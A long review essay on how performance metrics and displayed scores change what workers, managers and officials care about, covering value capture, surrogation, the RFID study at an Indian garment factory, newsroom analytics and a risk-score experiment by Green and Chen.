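Nguyen gives several reasons why people who have to work with a metric often let it influence them beyond what they put in their reports. One is that people tend to trust information because it is in numbers, whatever the quality of the method behind it. Nguyen suggests that this is partly because numbers are so familiar. Psychologists have found that people take a claim being easy to understand as a sign that it is true, and are more likely to believe one printed in a more legible font.

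A standard measure also makes decisions easier to justify to strangers because it leaves out local detail. In an example Nguyen borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator, but it doesn't show how many people the land can feed.

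A clear goal is pleasant to have. Games offer relief from conflicting and uncertain aims, and someone who adopts a metric gets some of that relief in ordinary life. If colleagues adopt the same metric, they no longer need to explain to each other what they care about.

These reasons affect different quantities in the warehouse manager's rule. Too much trust in numbers is a mistaken belief. An easy justification protects the manager from blame, so it is part of s, the personal reward. A manager can defend a fast night to head office with one figure, but has to describe the sore backs of particular people to defend a slow one. Only the pleasure of a clear goal is a direct reason to care about the number for its own sake.

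Nguyen objects to value capture because it means people outsource their deliberation about values. As with other outsourcing, they get something quickly, but it may not fit. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that we try out a goal, live with it for a while, and treat interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits us. When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, the climbing brought misery and dread. Nguyen enjoyed it only after starting to look for elegant routes instead. A climber can change goals in this way, but a Fitbit owner can't change how the device counts steps. Nguyen compares the owner's consent to accepting a phone's licence agreement, which can only be accepted or refused as a whole.

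Nguyen thinks that choosing a better metric wouldn't solve this problem. A large organisation needs figures that many people can collect in the same way and add together, so any metric it uses will be narrow and hard to adjust. People who adopt such a metric will give little attention to whatever falls outside it, or dismiss it as unimportant.

If that is right, an operator who adopts the system's objective should start to overlook its side effects. But Nguyen infers this loss of attention from the general idea that values direct attention, and doesn't cite a measurement of it. The argument is also mainly about harm to the captured people and groups, whose lives go less well under values that fit them badly, so harm to others needs separate evidence.

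### Ridge's defence of simple values

In *The Value of Value Capture*, Ridge (2021) replies to an earlier version of the argument in Nguyen's book on games. Ridge points out that "wrong values" can mean two things. Values may be inaccurate, because they misrepresent what is good, or harmful to hold, because they make the person's life go worse. The two usually go together, but some people are better off with inaccurate values.

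Ridge's main example is a person with a high risk of alcoholism. Ideally, this person would drink occasionally and in moderation. Any single drink brings real pleasure and is very unlikely to lead to alcoholism, so it seems reasonable to have one on each occasion, but a long series of such decisions can end in disaster. Ridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma between the person's selves at different times, in which each self does better by drinking but all do worse if they all drink.

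Suppose a drink gives 1 unit of pleasure on the evening someone has it and takes away 0.02 units on each of a hundred evenings, including that one. Drinking on any one evening makes that evening better by 0.98 units, whatever the person does on the others. But if they drink on all hundred, each evening comes to 1 − (100 × 0.02) = −1, compared with 0 if they never drink.

"I should never drink" is therefore too simple, but believing it may protect this person better than a more accurate judgement would. Ridge thinks apps can help people keep such a belief. One app, Nomo, counts a user's sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. But Alcoholics Anonymous teaches that a member is only one drink away from being a drunk, and Ridge mentions some evidence that people who believe this binge after a single lapse because they assume all is lost. A milder belief, such as that the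 risk is never worth it, might work better.

The disagreement between Nguyen and Ridge is fairly narrow. Both think value capture is sometimes worth its downsides, and both worry that employers use game-like scores to exploit workers. Ridge defends such scores mainly for people who choose them freely.

His argument is still useful in the warehouse. Each approval of a faster line adds only a little strain, but over a year the strain adds up to a lot. A manager who believed that the top speed was never acceptable might protect workers better than one who weighed every proposal separately. Parcels per hour is just as simple, but it pushes the manager toward faster lines. For the workers, the simplicity of the manager's values matters less than whether those values include their health.

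### Mistaking a measure for the aim

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*. Managers surrogate when they fail to fully appreciate that a measure only represents a strategic aim, and so act as though the measure were the aim. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might track satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates treats the survey score as if it were satisfaction.

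Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents, while value capture is a change in what a person cares about. Both can lead to the same decision. Suppose a telephone company surveys customers after they call, and a manager can afford only one of two projects. The first would cut the wait for refunds from three weeks to three days. It is worth 50 to customers on some common scale, but would raise the survey score by only 2 points because customers waiting for a refund rarely get the survey. The second would give staff a friendlier script, which is worth 10 to customers on the same scale and would raise the score by 6 points.

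Managers might value the projects in different ways. One believes that each survey point represents 10 units of benefit to customers. Another knows the true benefits but also values each point at 12 for its own sake. A third gets a bonus worth 12 per point.

| Manager | Value of refunds project | Value of script project | Choice | Choice after learning the true benefits | Choice if the firm also ends the bonus |
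|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the score as a rough guide | 50 | 10 | refunds | refunds | refunds |
| Takes the score for satisfaction | 20 | 60 | script | refunds | refunds |
| Cares about the score itself | 50 + 24 = 74 | 10 + 72 = 82 | script | script | script |
| Earns a bonus on the score | 50 + 24 = 74 | 10 + 72 = 82 | script | script | refunds |

The second manager is surrogating, and correcting the mistake is enough to change the manager's decision. The third has adopted the score as a goal, as in value capture, and the fourth is complying with an incentive.

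Application capture makes it harder to distinguish surrogation from a change in what someone cares about. Nguyen's academic still professes to value truth but uses citations to decide which articles have achieved it, which closely resembles surrogation. One test would be to show the academic an excellent article that nobody has cited. An academic who had mistaken citations for quality should change their mind about the article, but one who had come to care about citations would still count it as a failure.

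Researchers sometimes use the term surrogation for behaviour that doesn't involve a mistake. The bank Wells Fargo wanted to sell more products to each customer and measured its success by the number of accounts per customer. UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* presents the opening of 3.5 million unauthorised accounts there as a famous example of surrogation. Executives may have mistaken the number of accounts for good relationships with customers. But staff who opened accounts nobody had asked for could hardly have believed they were serving customers, so their behaviour looks more like compliance.

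### Pay, presence and effort

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less when it depended on several measures of that aim. They had predicted this from the theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, such as "Will this raise the survey score?" instead of "Will this please our customers?" Having several measures makes it less tempting to treat any one of them as the aim.

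Pay complicates the interpretation, because a manager who earns more for a higher survey score has a good reason to pursue the score without mistaking it for the aim. A later accounting study, *Surrogation*, reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Money can make the tendency stronger.

The same study supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this effort in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to those describing strategies. This fits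 the idea that a measure is easier to grasp than the aim behind it. More brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

Black and colleagues conclude that more cognitive involvement can reduce surrogation. The association doesn't prove this, since people who take longer over their answers may be more careful in other ways. Still, the findings on effort make more sense if surrogation is a mistake, because people who had come to value the score for its own sake would have less reason to abandon it after more thought. However, thinking might also remind them of what they used to care about.

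If effort is what matters, operators who have to make many quick decisions should be especially likely to surrogate.

### Remedies

Managers seem to keep a strategy in mind better when they help choose it. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who took part in selecting a strategy surrogated less. They were surprised to find no such benefit from deliberating about the strategy without choosing it.

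This is hard to reconcile with the view that surrogation comes only from too little thought, because deliberation is also thinking. Managers who choose a strategy may become more committed to it, and commitment is closer to how much they value an aim than to what they believe. If so, people resist a misleading measure partly because they care about the aim behind it. Most operators lack this protection because someone else decided what their system should pursue.

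Nguyen gives a reason not to expect too much from participation. In a slightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at Nguyen's university met to agree on goals that would protect their departments. Nguyen wanted creative work to be one of them. But the group needed targets that a changing set of representatives could track for years, so it settled on 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Although everyone had a say, the goals were still limited to what the group could easily count. Nguyen calls this *value swamping*, to distinguish it from the capture of people's values by an outside measure.

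Another remedy is to let managers change the measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, describes an experiment on investment in new products. The researchers varied whether the measurement system was flexible and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed more quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

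UNSW Business School illustrates the idea with a carmaker that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers may keep adding gadgets even after customers start to want better after-sales service. Under a flexible system, the managers could add a measure of innovation in service. The researchers think this works because managers who are free to change a measure have to ask whether it still suits the strategy, and so notice that the measure and the strategy are different.

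Nguyen's account of metrics suggests a strong reason for large organisations not to let each warehouse alter its own measure: head office could no longer compare the warehouses. Managers might also pick measures that flatter them. An operator usually has even less freedom than a manager in these experiments, because changing an automated system's goal is its designers' job.

Nguyen proposes *value federalism*, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. Some goals, such as raising vaccination rates, need one shared measure. Others are better left to small groups or individuals, who can adapt them. People would use a large-scale measure for the collective task and keep it out of the rest of their lives. Nguyen offers this as a principle and doesn't test whether people can do it.

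### Who bears the loss

In most of this research, a manager who surrogates, or treats a measure as the goal it stands for, makes a decision that is bad for the firm. Researchers usually treat harm to customers or local people as incidental, if they consider it at all. UNSW Business School mentions a mining company that takes a high sustainability rating as proof of success, although the company has brought no lasting benefit to nearby communities. But this example is only an illustration, and the experiment was about product innovation.

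*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) is an exception. Eighty online participants played the general manager of a fictional city's water treatment plant. They had to reduce costs by choosing one of nine chemical treatments. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but participants read that lower-quality water could seriously affect residents who were very old, very young or in poor health.

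One group received a fixed bonus of $5, and the other received 20 per cent of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency. Akinyele numbered the treatments from one to nine and counted a higher choice as more surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay. The difference, about one standard deviation, is large for a psychological experiment and very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 20.22, p < 0.001).

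Akinyele also had half the participants read that the city council was rigid and wanted the largest savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and the other half that it was flexible and took the warnings into account. Participants noticed the difference, but it had little effect on their choices, which averaged 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one. That gap could easily be due to chance.

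Akinyele attributes the effect of pay to *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. On this account, participants with performance pay focused on the savings and overlooked the water. But the reported results include no check on what they noticed. A simpler possible explanation is that they saw the risk to residents and accepted it because larger savings earned them more money.

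Akinyele's result also probably isn't an example of surrogation as Choi and colleagues define it. Cost savings don't represent safe water in the way a survey score is meant to represent satisfaction. They are a separate goal that conflicts with safety. The result therefore shows that people will accept more risk to others when they are paid to, at least in a scenario where nobody will drink the water.

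The group on fixed pay is more relevant to goal adoption. These participants earned the same whichever treatment they chose, so they could have picked the best one for residents without losing money. On average they went almost halfway up the list. They may have taken on the plant's goal of saving money, or simply followed their instructions to cut costs. They may also have thought that any water within the acceptable range was safe enough. Asking them how dangerous they thought each treatment was would have helped separate these explanations.

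Even a perfect remedy would only get managers to pursue the firm's strategy again. That helps the telephone company's customers, because the company's strategy is to satisfy them. But if a firm's strategy is to cut costs, a manager who recognizes that a measure of savings is flawed will find better ways to cut costs, and that may not make the water any safer to drink.

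## Live output figures at work

The participants in these experiments made a few choices on behalf of an imaginary organisation. Many real workers see a figure for their own output change all day, and seeing it might be enough to make them try to raise it. This is hard to establish, because employers who measure output usually also reward or punish people for it. At a garment factory in India, however, managers gave some workers a live count of their output and then did almost nothing with the data.

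### A screen at every sewing machine

Ranganathan and Benson studied this factory in *A Numbers Game* (2020). It made men's suits on nine trouser lines and three jacket lines. Each worker performed one operation, such as sewing a coin pocket, for a fixed daily wage that started at about $4. In late 2012 managers installed scanners on three of the lines overnight and without warning. From then on, workers on those lines began each garment by scanning its radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, which carries a code that a nearby device can read. A small screen showed how many pieces they had done and their efficiency, meaning their pace as a percentage of a target. The targets had not changed, but previously workers had rarely known how close they were to meeting them.

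Senior managers expected supervisors to use the figures to find and reprimand slow workers. But the supervisors could see the data only on a computer on another floor, and they kept walking along the lines and shouting at people to hurry, as they had before. When Ranganathan and Benson asked for the individual figures, they learned nobody had ever downloaded them. Pay rises still depended mostly on seniority, and workers told the researchers they expected no reward or punishment. The value of s in the warehouse manager's rule hardly changed.

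Managers installed the scanners on two trouser lines on 1 October 2012 and on one jacket line on 1 December. They picked the lines closest to the offices of the engineers who maintained the equipment, regardless of how well those lines were performing. Workers hadn't chosen their lines, because the factory hired most people who walked in and gave them whatever job was vacant. This makes the change a natural experiment. A busy season or a new manager would affect all the lines, so the lines without scanners show roughly what would have happened had none been installed. The two starting dates also make it less likely that a single event explains the results for both products.

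Ranganathan and Benson had daily records from 2009 to 2014. Clerks counted finished garments by hand throughout, so the scanners didn't change how the factory measured a line's output.

| Lines | Efficiency before | Efficiency after | Change (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% | +8.8 |
| Trousers, without scanners | 59.4% | 60.1% | +0.7 |
| Jackets, with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% | −4.9 |
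| Jackets, without scanners | 57.5% | 62.1% | +4.5 |

Relative to the change on the lines without scanners, efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points for trousers, about 12.5 per cent of its earlier level, and fell by 9.4 points for jackets. Across all twelve lines, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

Ranganathan and Benson attribute the difference to the complexity of the work. The factory allowed about 29 minutes of labour for a pair of trousers and 88 for a jacket. Trouser workers mostly thought the number of pieces was a fair measure of their work. Jacket workers saw their work as a craft. One explained that the smallest error in a side seam causes a wrinkle, so the number of pieces isn't all that matters.

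Jackets and trousers differ in other ways too, so Ranganathan and Benson also compared operations within the trouser lines. Efficiency rose by about 5 points on operations allotted up to 45 seconds and fell by about 4 points on longer ones. The drop is statistically significant, but the rise narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

The result for jackets is less secure than it looks because it comes from a single line. Between 2009 and the arrival of the scanners, that line was on average 11.2 points more efficient than the other two. But the gap was only about 3 points in the final year before the scanners, according to monthly figures in the paper's appendix, compared with 1.8 points afterwards. The line's own efficiency averaged about 63 per cent in that final year and 64 per cent with scanners. Ranganathan and Benson cite the monthly figures because the gap did not steadily narrow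 during that year, but most of the 9.4-point fall in the line's lead seems to have happened before the scanners arrived. The longer trouser operations are better evidence that a live count can slow people down.

The factory's managers apparently believed the loss was real. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* (2020) reports that they stopped using the devices for jackets and moved them to trouser lines in the company's other factories.

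### A private game

To find out why the display had any effect, Ranganathan and a research assistant spent a year at the factory from June 2014. They kept the workers' hours, ate with them and conducted about 40 interviews. The scanners had been there for a year and a half by then, so the novelty had probably worn off. Workers described "slipping into a game without even realizing it". Ranganathan and Benson call this *auto-gamification* and identify three conditions that made it possible.

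Workers had a clear personal objective. Many decided that winning meant reaching 100 per cent, perhaps because Indian exams are marked out of 100. The factory's engineers expected only 80 per cent, and the average was about 60. Some workers realised that 100 was almost impossible and chose a lower goal.

Workers could compete against their own past performance. One woman who managed 80 per cent one day would aim for 81 the next. They also got private feedback in real time, since the numbers on their screens changed with every scan and were hard for others to read from a distance. One man compared watching them to following live cricket scores. One afternoon, a woman who usually finished about 230 pieces a day had only 179 on her screen, and she worked with complete concentration until the bell rang at half past five.

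Pay and discipline don't explain this behaviour well, but new information might explain part of it. The screen showed workers how fast they were going, which would help anyone who already wanted to reach the target. But some of their comments suggest they also cared about the figure itself. One trouser worker didn't much like her operation but liked the machine, and said that if her efficiency dropped she had lost, "game over".

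Workers also seem to have pursued the goal only while at the workbench. The researchers sat with them during breaks and never heard them discuss their numbers, which fits Nguyen's view that people drop a game's goal when the game ends. Unlike a board game, though, this one started again every morning, and the gain for trousers is an average over more than two years.

Other details suggest that the game wasn't purely private. A supervisor said that workers who reached 95 per cent called supervisors over to show them, so some of them wanted recognition. A jacket worker called the device a "watchman machine", although nobody was watching. Because every scanner provided all three conditions at once, the study can't show which of them a workplace needs. Ranganathan and Benson say they could not test the game explanation with their productivity data.

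They also can't show whether simple work suits a live count because the count measures it fairly or because short tasks make the number change more often. Workers were allowed 11 seconds to sew in a care label and 57 to attach a waistband. A number that changes every few seconds could hold someone's attention even if they don't think it measures anything important.

One jacket worker's experience supports that possibility. She found it "hard not to get sucked into the RFID countdown game", but she didn't enjoy it, and she produced less than before. She paid attention to the figure without accepting it as a standard for her work, which resembles the introjected regulation described earlier.

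### Making out

Workers made a game of output figures long before screens could show a live count. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machinist in an American factory and described its main game in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The machinists earned a bonus for producing more than 100 per cent of a quota, and they called reaching their chosen level "making out". According to the passage quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some were satisfied with 125 per cent, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, the most that anyone was supposed to produce.

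According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), Burawoy thought that neither coercion nor the bonus was enough to explain how much the machinists cared about winning, and that winning gave them relief from tedious work. Burawoy was preoccupied with winning too.

Burawoy mainly argues that playing the game produces consent to its rules. A machinist who spends the day working out how to reach 125 per cent has little reason to ask who set the quota or who profits from the extra parts. Managers therefore tolerated the game and even encouraged it. Machinists could consent to the rules without admiring the company or agreeing with its aims.

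The machinists' limit of 140 per cent shows that their goal was not quite the company's, because someone who had come to value output for its own sake would have no reason to stop there. They had adopted the goal of making out, which led them to produce more parts, but only up to a limit they all recognised.

Making out was also a social game. Machinists asked each other how they were doing, and those who did well gained status. In the Indian factory, each worker played alone. Ranganathan and Benson worry that solitary games could make it harder for unions to organise, because workers no longer meet even to complain about what stops them from winning.

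Burawoy's theory also predicts that people will lose interest in a target if the outcome is too uncertain, but a recent case in Germany seems to contradict this. Casas Gonzalez (2025) observed workers at an electronics manufacturer who thought that the outcome of their work was too uncertain and their targets impracticable. They still tried very hard to meet the targets, and organised themselves informally to do so, outside their managers' orders. The Indian workers who aimed for 100 per cent were also very unlikely to reach their target, so a figure apparently doesn't have to be attainable for people to pursue it.

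### Games that managers impose

Managers have tried to get the same effort by designing games themselves. In *Mandatory Fun* (2013), Mollick and Rothbard tested one such game at a fast-growing start-up that sold discounted deals from local businesses. They invited 448 salespeople to take part for 18 days. *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, in strategy+business, puts the number of people in the study at 242.

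One group played a basketball game created by professional designers. A sale to someone who had contacted the company through its website counted as a layup (an easy shot from close to the basket), and a sale from a cold call counted as a jump shot. Large screens showed how the teams were doing, and the winners received champagne but no money. A second group saw only a leaderboard, and a third had neither the game nor a leaderboard.

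Mollick and Rothbard took the idea of consent from Burawoy but measured it as an attitude. Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work* reports that their survey asked whether people had followed the game closely, understood its rules and found it fair. The game made people who consented feel better about their work and people who didn't feel worse. The article also reports that the game did not improve the sales performance of those who consented, and that performance fell slightly among those who did not.

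Mollick and Rothbard could randomly assign people to the game, but couldn't randomly assign who consented to it. Salespeople who followed the game closely may already have been more cheerful or more interested in sport. The survey also had no questions about whether they wanted to win or cared more about sales than before. The experiment therefore shows that an imposed game can please some people and annoy others, but provides little evidence about goal adoption. Mollick suggested that the salespeople were already highly motivated, which would have left the game little room to increase sales.

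In a second experiment, about 150 students had to play a game but could choose between a farming theme and one about orcs and wizards. Both versions had the same rules and goals. Some students got the theme they had not chosen, and they reported being less attentive. People seem to accept a goal more readily if they have some say, even over something as trivial as the characters.

Imposed scores sometimes change behaviour. At a conference that Knowledge at Wharton covered, Jonna Koivisto described a two-year study in which badges for completed tasks increased activity at an online retailer. Richard Landers reported that people aim for the top of a leaderboard without being told to. In his study, the leaderboard rewarded time and effort on a training course, and people who spent more time on the course also learned more.

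### Audience figures in newsrooms

Unlike most of the trouser workers, journalists have a competing idea of what makes good work, since they have traditionally relied on colleagues and editors, more than on readers, to tell them whether a story is good. In the 2010s, most journalists began to see live figures for how many people were reading each article.

The sociologist Caitlin Petre studied *The New York Times*, the blog publisher Gawker Media and Chartbeat, a company that sells newsrooms a dashboard of live figures. In the Tow Center's *Chartbeat and the Making of Web Analytics*, Petre explains that the company had to win over customers who distrusted its product. One employee said that what matters is "the feeling that the number produces". Chartbeat therefore designed the dashboard to soften bad news, make good news easy to celebrate and show respect for journalists' judgement. Petre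 told CNN that some journalists found the dashboard addictive, and that it imitated digital games by encouraging them to raise their scores. According to *Study metrics have powerful influence over journalists morale*, a sudden rise in shares could make journalists feel triumphant, while poor figures left them anxious and less motivated.

These feelings don't necessarily mean that journalists had accepted traffic as a measure of good journalism. In January 2012, the editor of Gawker.com assigned a different writer each day for two weeks to do nothing but attract as many visitors as possible. He called this "traffic-whoring duty". Petre (2022), in *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?*, interprets the experiment as a way to get the traffic the site needed while keeping the pursuit of it separate from the rest of the work. The writers were following an assignment, and the editor's name for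 it showed his low opinion of the task.

Many journalists at the *Times* thought it was fine to use audience figures to decide when to publish an article or how to promote it, but not to decide what to write about. They differed on whether the figures should affect where a story appeared. Petre quotes a reporter who thought that popularity should not determine how prominently the paper displays a story, while an editor said that the news desk used the figures to find stories it might put on the home page. Petre doubts that presentation and content can be kept apart, because the layout of a front page also shows readers what is important. If Petre is right, the figures may have influenced editorial decisions that the staff believed they were making without them.

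Open hostility to audience figures declined over the decade. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) combines two sets of fieldwork to explain the decline. Some journalists distinguished good metrics from bad ones. Others came to see clicks as feedback from the public, or argued that popular articles paid for serious ones. Most of these are changes in what journalists believed the figures represented. A journalist who believes that clicks show what the public needs can pursue them without giving up any earlier value, though this might be surrogation if the belief is wrong.

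Christin and Petre also found that attempts at reconciliation could fail when managers linked clicks to revenue too explicitly, with morale falling and journalists resisting. A financial reason for pursuing a figure can apparently make people less willing to treat it as their own goal.

### New York and Paris

Audience figures affected different people in American and French newsrooms. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) draws on four years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews in the two countries. Part of the research compares two news sites, which The Society Pages identifies by the pseudonyms TheNotebook, in New York, and LaPlace, in Paris. The New York editors based important decisions on the figures, but their staff writers paid the figures relatively little attention. In Paris, the editors had mixed feelings about the figures, while the writers fixated on them.

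Christin explains the writers' different reactions by the history of journalism in the two countries and the role it has played in public life. Pressure from above doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since we would then expect the New York writers to be more concerned. In a post for the LSE (2015), Christin writes that clicks have several meanings, connected with both advertising revenue and the public sphere. A writer who thinks of clicks as a commercial matter can leave them to an editor, but one who hopes to take part in public debate may see a low number as a sign that nobody is listening.

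On this interpretation, the Paris writers' fixation would come partly from already wanting an audience, because they could now see on the screen whether they had one. Interviews and observation can't easily separate this from a new attachment to the number, and a comparison of two sites can't rule out other differences between them. Still, the comparison shows that people can become absorbed in a figure that their bosses are ambivalent about, and ignore one that their bosses use every day.

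### Tricks against the count

Warehouse workers at Amazon have much less freedom to ignore their figures. Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying workers in the company's fulfilment centres, interviewing 16 of them and observing online communities. The tracking system combines productivity metrics with scanners, other devices, and barcodes on products and workers' badges. Earlier research they review found that warehouses compare each worker's pace with a set rate, and that managers use the scores to discipline or dismiss people.

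Cheon and Erickson found discrepancies between the labour the system records and the labour people do, which someone then has to sort out. A worker can therefore put in the effort and still have an inaccurate figure. Workers said they were treated as numbers, and some of the Indian jacket workers complained of this in almost the same words. The jacket workers had no reason to fear dismissal over their scores, so the threat of punishment can't be the only source of this resentment. People also object to a figure that leaves out much of their work.

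Amazon workers use what they call "tricks" against the system. Cheon and Erickson keep the workers' word rather than use a more neutral term such as "coping strategies". They see the tricks as work games in Burawoy's sense, because the tricks give workers some control over the job while keeping them engaged in it. They distinguish active consent-resistance, passive consent-resistance and non-consenting resistance. The first two labels combine consent and resistance because Cheon and Erickson think workers often express both in the same behaviour.

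Workers' tricks can reveal more about their goals than their output records do. A worker who finds a way to raise the recorded rate without handling more goods presumably wants what a good rate brings, such as being left alone or keeping the job. This is compliance, even though the worker's record looks excellent. But outwitting the system can also become satisfying in itself. The worker would then have adopted a goal, though not the one Amazon's system is built to achieve.

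People who work through online platforms resist in similar ways. Cheon and Erickson cite studies of freelancers on Upwork, who learn how the platform's algorithms behave and then circumvent or manipulate them. Food couriers work out which tasks, hours and vehicles will serve them best. These workers study the system's objective closely to protect their own interests from it, so knowing a score in detail doesn't prove that a worker is devoted to it.

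Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of these responses is among Amazon's workers, and people who discuss their jobs online may have more complaints than those who don't. But even workers who didn't openly resist might not have accepted the rate. Other research in Cheon and Erickson's review suggests that algorithmic tracking is especially effective with people who are not used to stable employment and have few other job options. They may keep up the pace because they need the work.

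### When the figure becomes a goal

Seeing a live figure was enough to make many of the trouser workers pursue it. They thought that it measured their work fairly, they could raise it by their own effort, and nobody used it against them. The figure was also private, but privacy can't be essential, since Burawoy's machinists talked about their results constantly. A reward doesn't necessarily prevent people from adopting the goal either, because the machinists earned a bonus and still seemed to care about making out for its own sake.

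Whether people accept the figure as a standard of good work seems to matter more. Jacket workers, many journalists and Amazon workers had reasons to think the figure missed something important. They might still watch it closely, or even feel anxious about it, but they had another standard to judge it by. This explanation fits the interviews well, although none of these studies tested it by changing how fair people thought a figure was.

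None of these studies measured harm to customers or the public either. Ranganathan and Benson measured efficiency, which reflected quality only because workers lost time when inspectors returned a faulty piece. The head of trouser production told them that the scanners made workers focus on output until "everything else stopped mattering", which he considered acceptable for making trousers. This is the study's closest evidence that workers stopped caring about other things, but it is one manager's impression. Petre and Christin studied how journalists think about their readers, but did not measure whether readers were worse off.

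There is a little more evidence about co-workers, all of it from observation and interviews. Burawoy's machinists depended on other employees, such as the crib tenders who handed out tools. These employees gained nothing when a machinist made out, and they could keep him waiting if he had annoyed them. Cosmonaut's *Putting Labor Process in Play* (2025) describes how the game often led machinists to see such colleagues as obstacles. Since delays also cost the machinists money, the bonus may explain some of their impatience. strategy+business' *Are we having fun at work yet* reports interviews at two European telemarketing firms, where employees disliked the personality clashes that came with sales contests.

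The garment workers' game also differs from the warehouse manager's job because the workers bear the strain themselves. A trouser worker who speeds up to reach 81 per cent tires her own arms and can slow down when they hurt. When the manager approves a faster line, the strain falls on the people lifting the parcels, who can't change the setting.

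## How a displayed risk score changes the weighing of harms

The garment workers watched a count of their own output, whereas many officials now see a prediction about somebody else, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or that a borrower will stop paying. Such a score can give officials new information, which should sometimes change their decisions. To find out whether it also changes what they care about, a researcher has to know what they believed about the risk when they decided.

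In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) measured both how people estimate risk and how they weigh it against other aims when shown a risk score. They suspected that a score changes the weighing as well as the estimate. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves an official's estimate without changing how the official weighs the risk.

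Earlier experiments could not show whether seeing a risk score makes people care more about risk or only changes their estimates of it. In one, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and those who saw a score were harsher on a high-risk defendant and more lenient with a low-risk one. In another, 340 judges who saw a score became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

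### Who predicted and who decided

Green and Chen recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of the 2,140 who passed their checks. In the pretrial setting, 1,040 people read about defendants charged with felonies. A released defendant may miss the trial or be arrested again, but detention takes away their liberty and makes it harder to prepare a defence. The other 1,100 people read about applications for government home-improvement loans for people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank. Rejecting an application avoids a possible default but defeats the purpose of the programme.

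The scores came from models that Green and Chen trained on the records of 47,141 released defendants and 45,218 home-improvement loans. Participants saw the predicted risk as a percentage, in steps of ten, with no advice about what to do, so unlike the Kentucky bail judges in Albright's study, they had no official recommendation to blame for their decisions. Those who made decisions received a flat $3, so a bonus cannot explain the result either.

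Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly assigned people to see the score or not, and to do one of two tasks. About three-quarters made decisions on 30 cases each. The rest estimated the risk in 40 cases each and could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

Green and Chen asked some people to estimate the chance of a default and others to make decisions, then used the first group's estimates to stand in for the second group's beliefs. For each case, they averaged about 18 estimates from people who had seen the score and about 18 from people who hadn't. They treated each average as the risk perceived by the people who made decisions under the same conditions. Asking everyone for both an estimate and a decision would have been simpler, but people who have just estimated the chance of a default are already thinking about defaults, whether or not they have seen a score. Asking for estimates would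 therefore have drawn the comparison group's attention to risk, which was the effect Green and Chen wanted to measure.

### Working the numbers

Green and Chen then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to relate the probability of a yes-or-no decision to other quantities. Leaving out its adjustments for individual participants, individual cases and progress through the experiment, the equation is:

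log-odds of refusal = a + b·r + S·(c + d·r)

A refusal means rejecting the loan or detaining the defendant. The perceived risk, r, is in units of ten percentage points, and S is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If the score changed only people's beliefs, it would alter only r, and c and d would both be zero. If c is positive and d is zero, people who saw the score refuse more often at every level of perceived risk. A positive d means that their refusals rise more steeply with perceived risk.

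| Setting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | −4.15 | 0.60 | +0.74 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Pretrial | −2.74 | 0.60 | −1.14 | +0.27 |

For a loan applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, r is 3. Without the score, the log-odds of rejection are −4.15 + (0.60 × 3) = −2.35, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^2.35), or 8.7 per cent. With the score, the log-odds are −2.35 + 0.74 + (0.05 × 3) = −1.46, and the probability is 18.8 per cent. At the same perceived risk, people who saw the score were more than twice as likely to reject the applicant.

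In the pretrial setting, the effect of displaying the score depended on the defendant's perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the probability of detention fell from 28 to 22 per cent when the score was displayed. At 60 per cent, it rose from 70 to 79 per cent. The score made no difference at a perceived risk of about 42 per cent, where c + d·r is zero.

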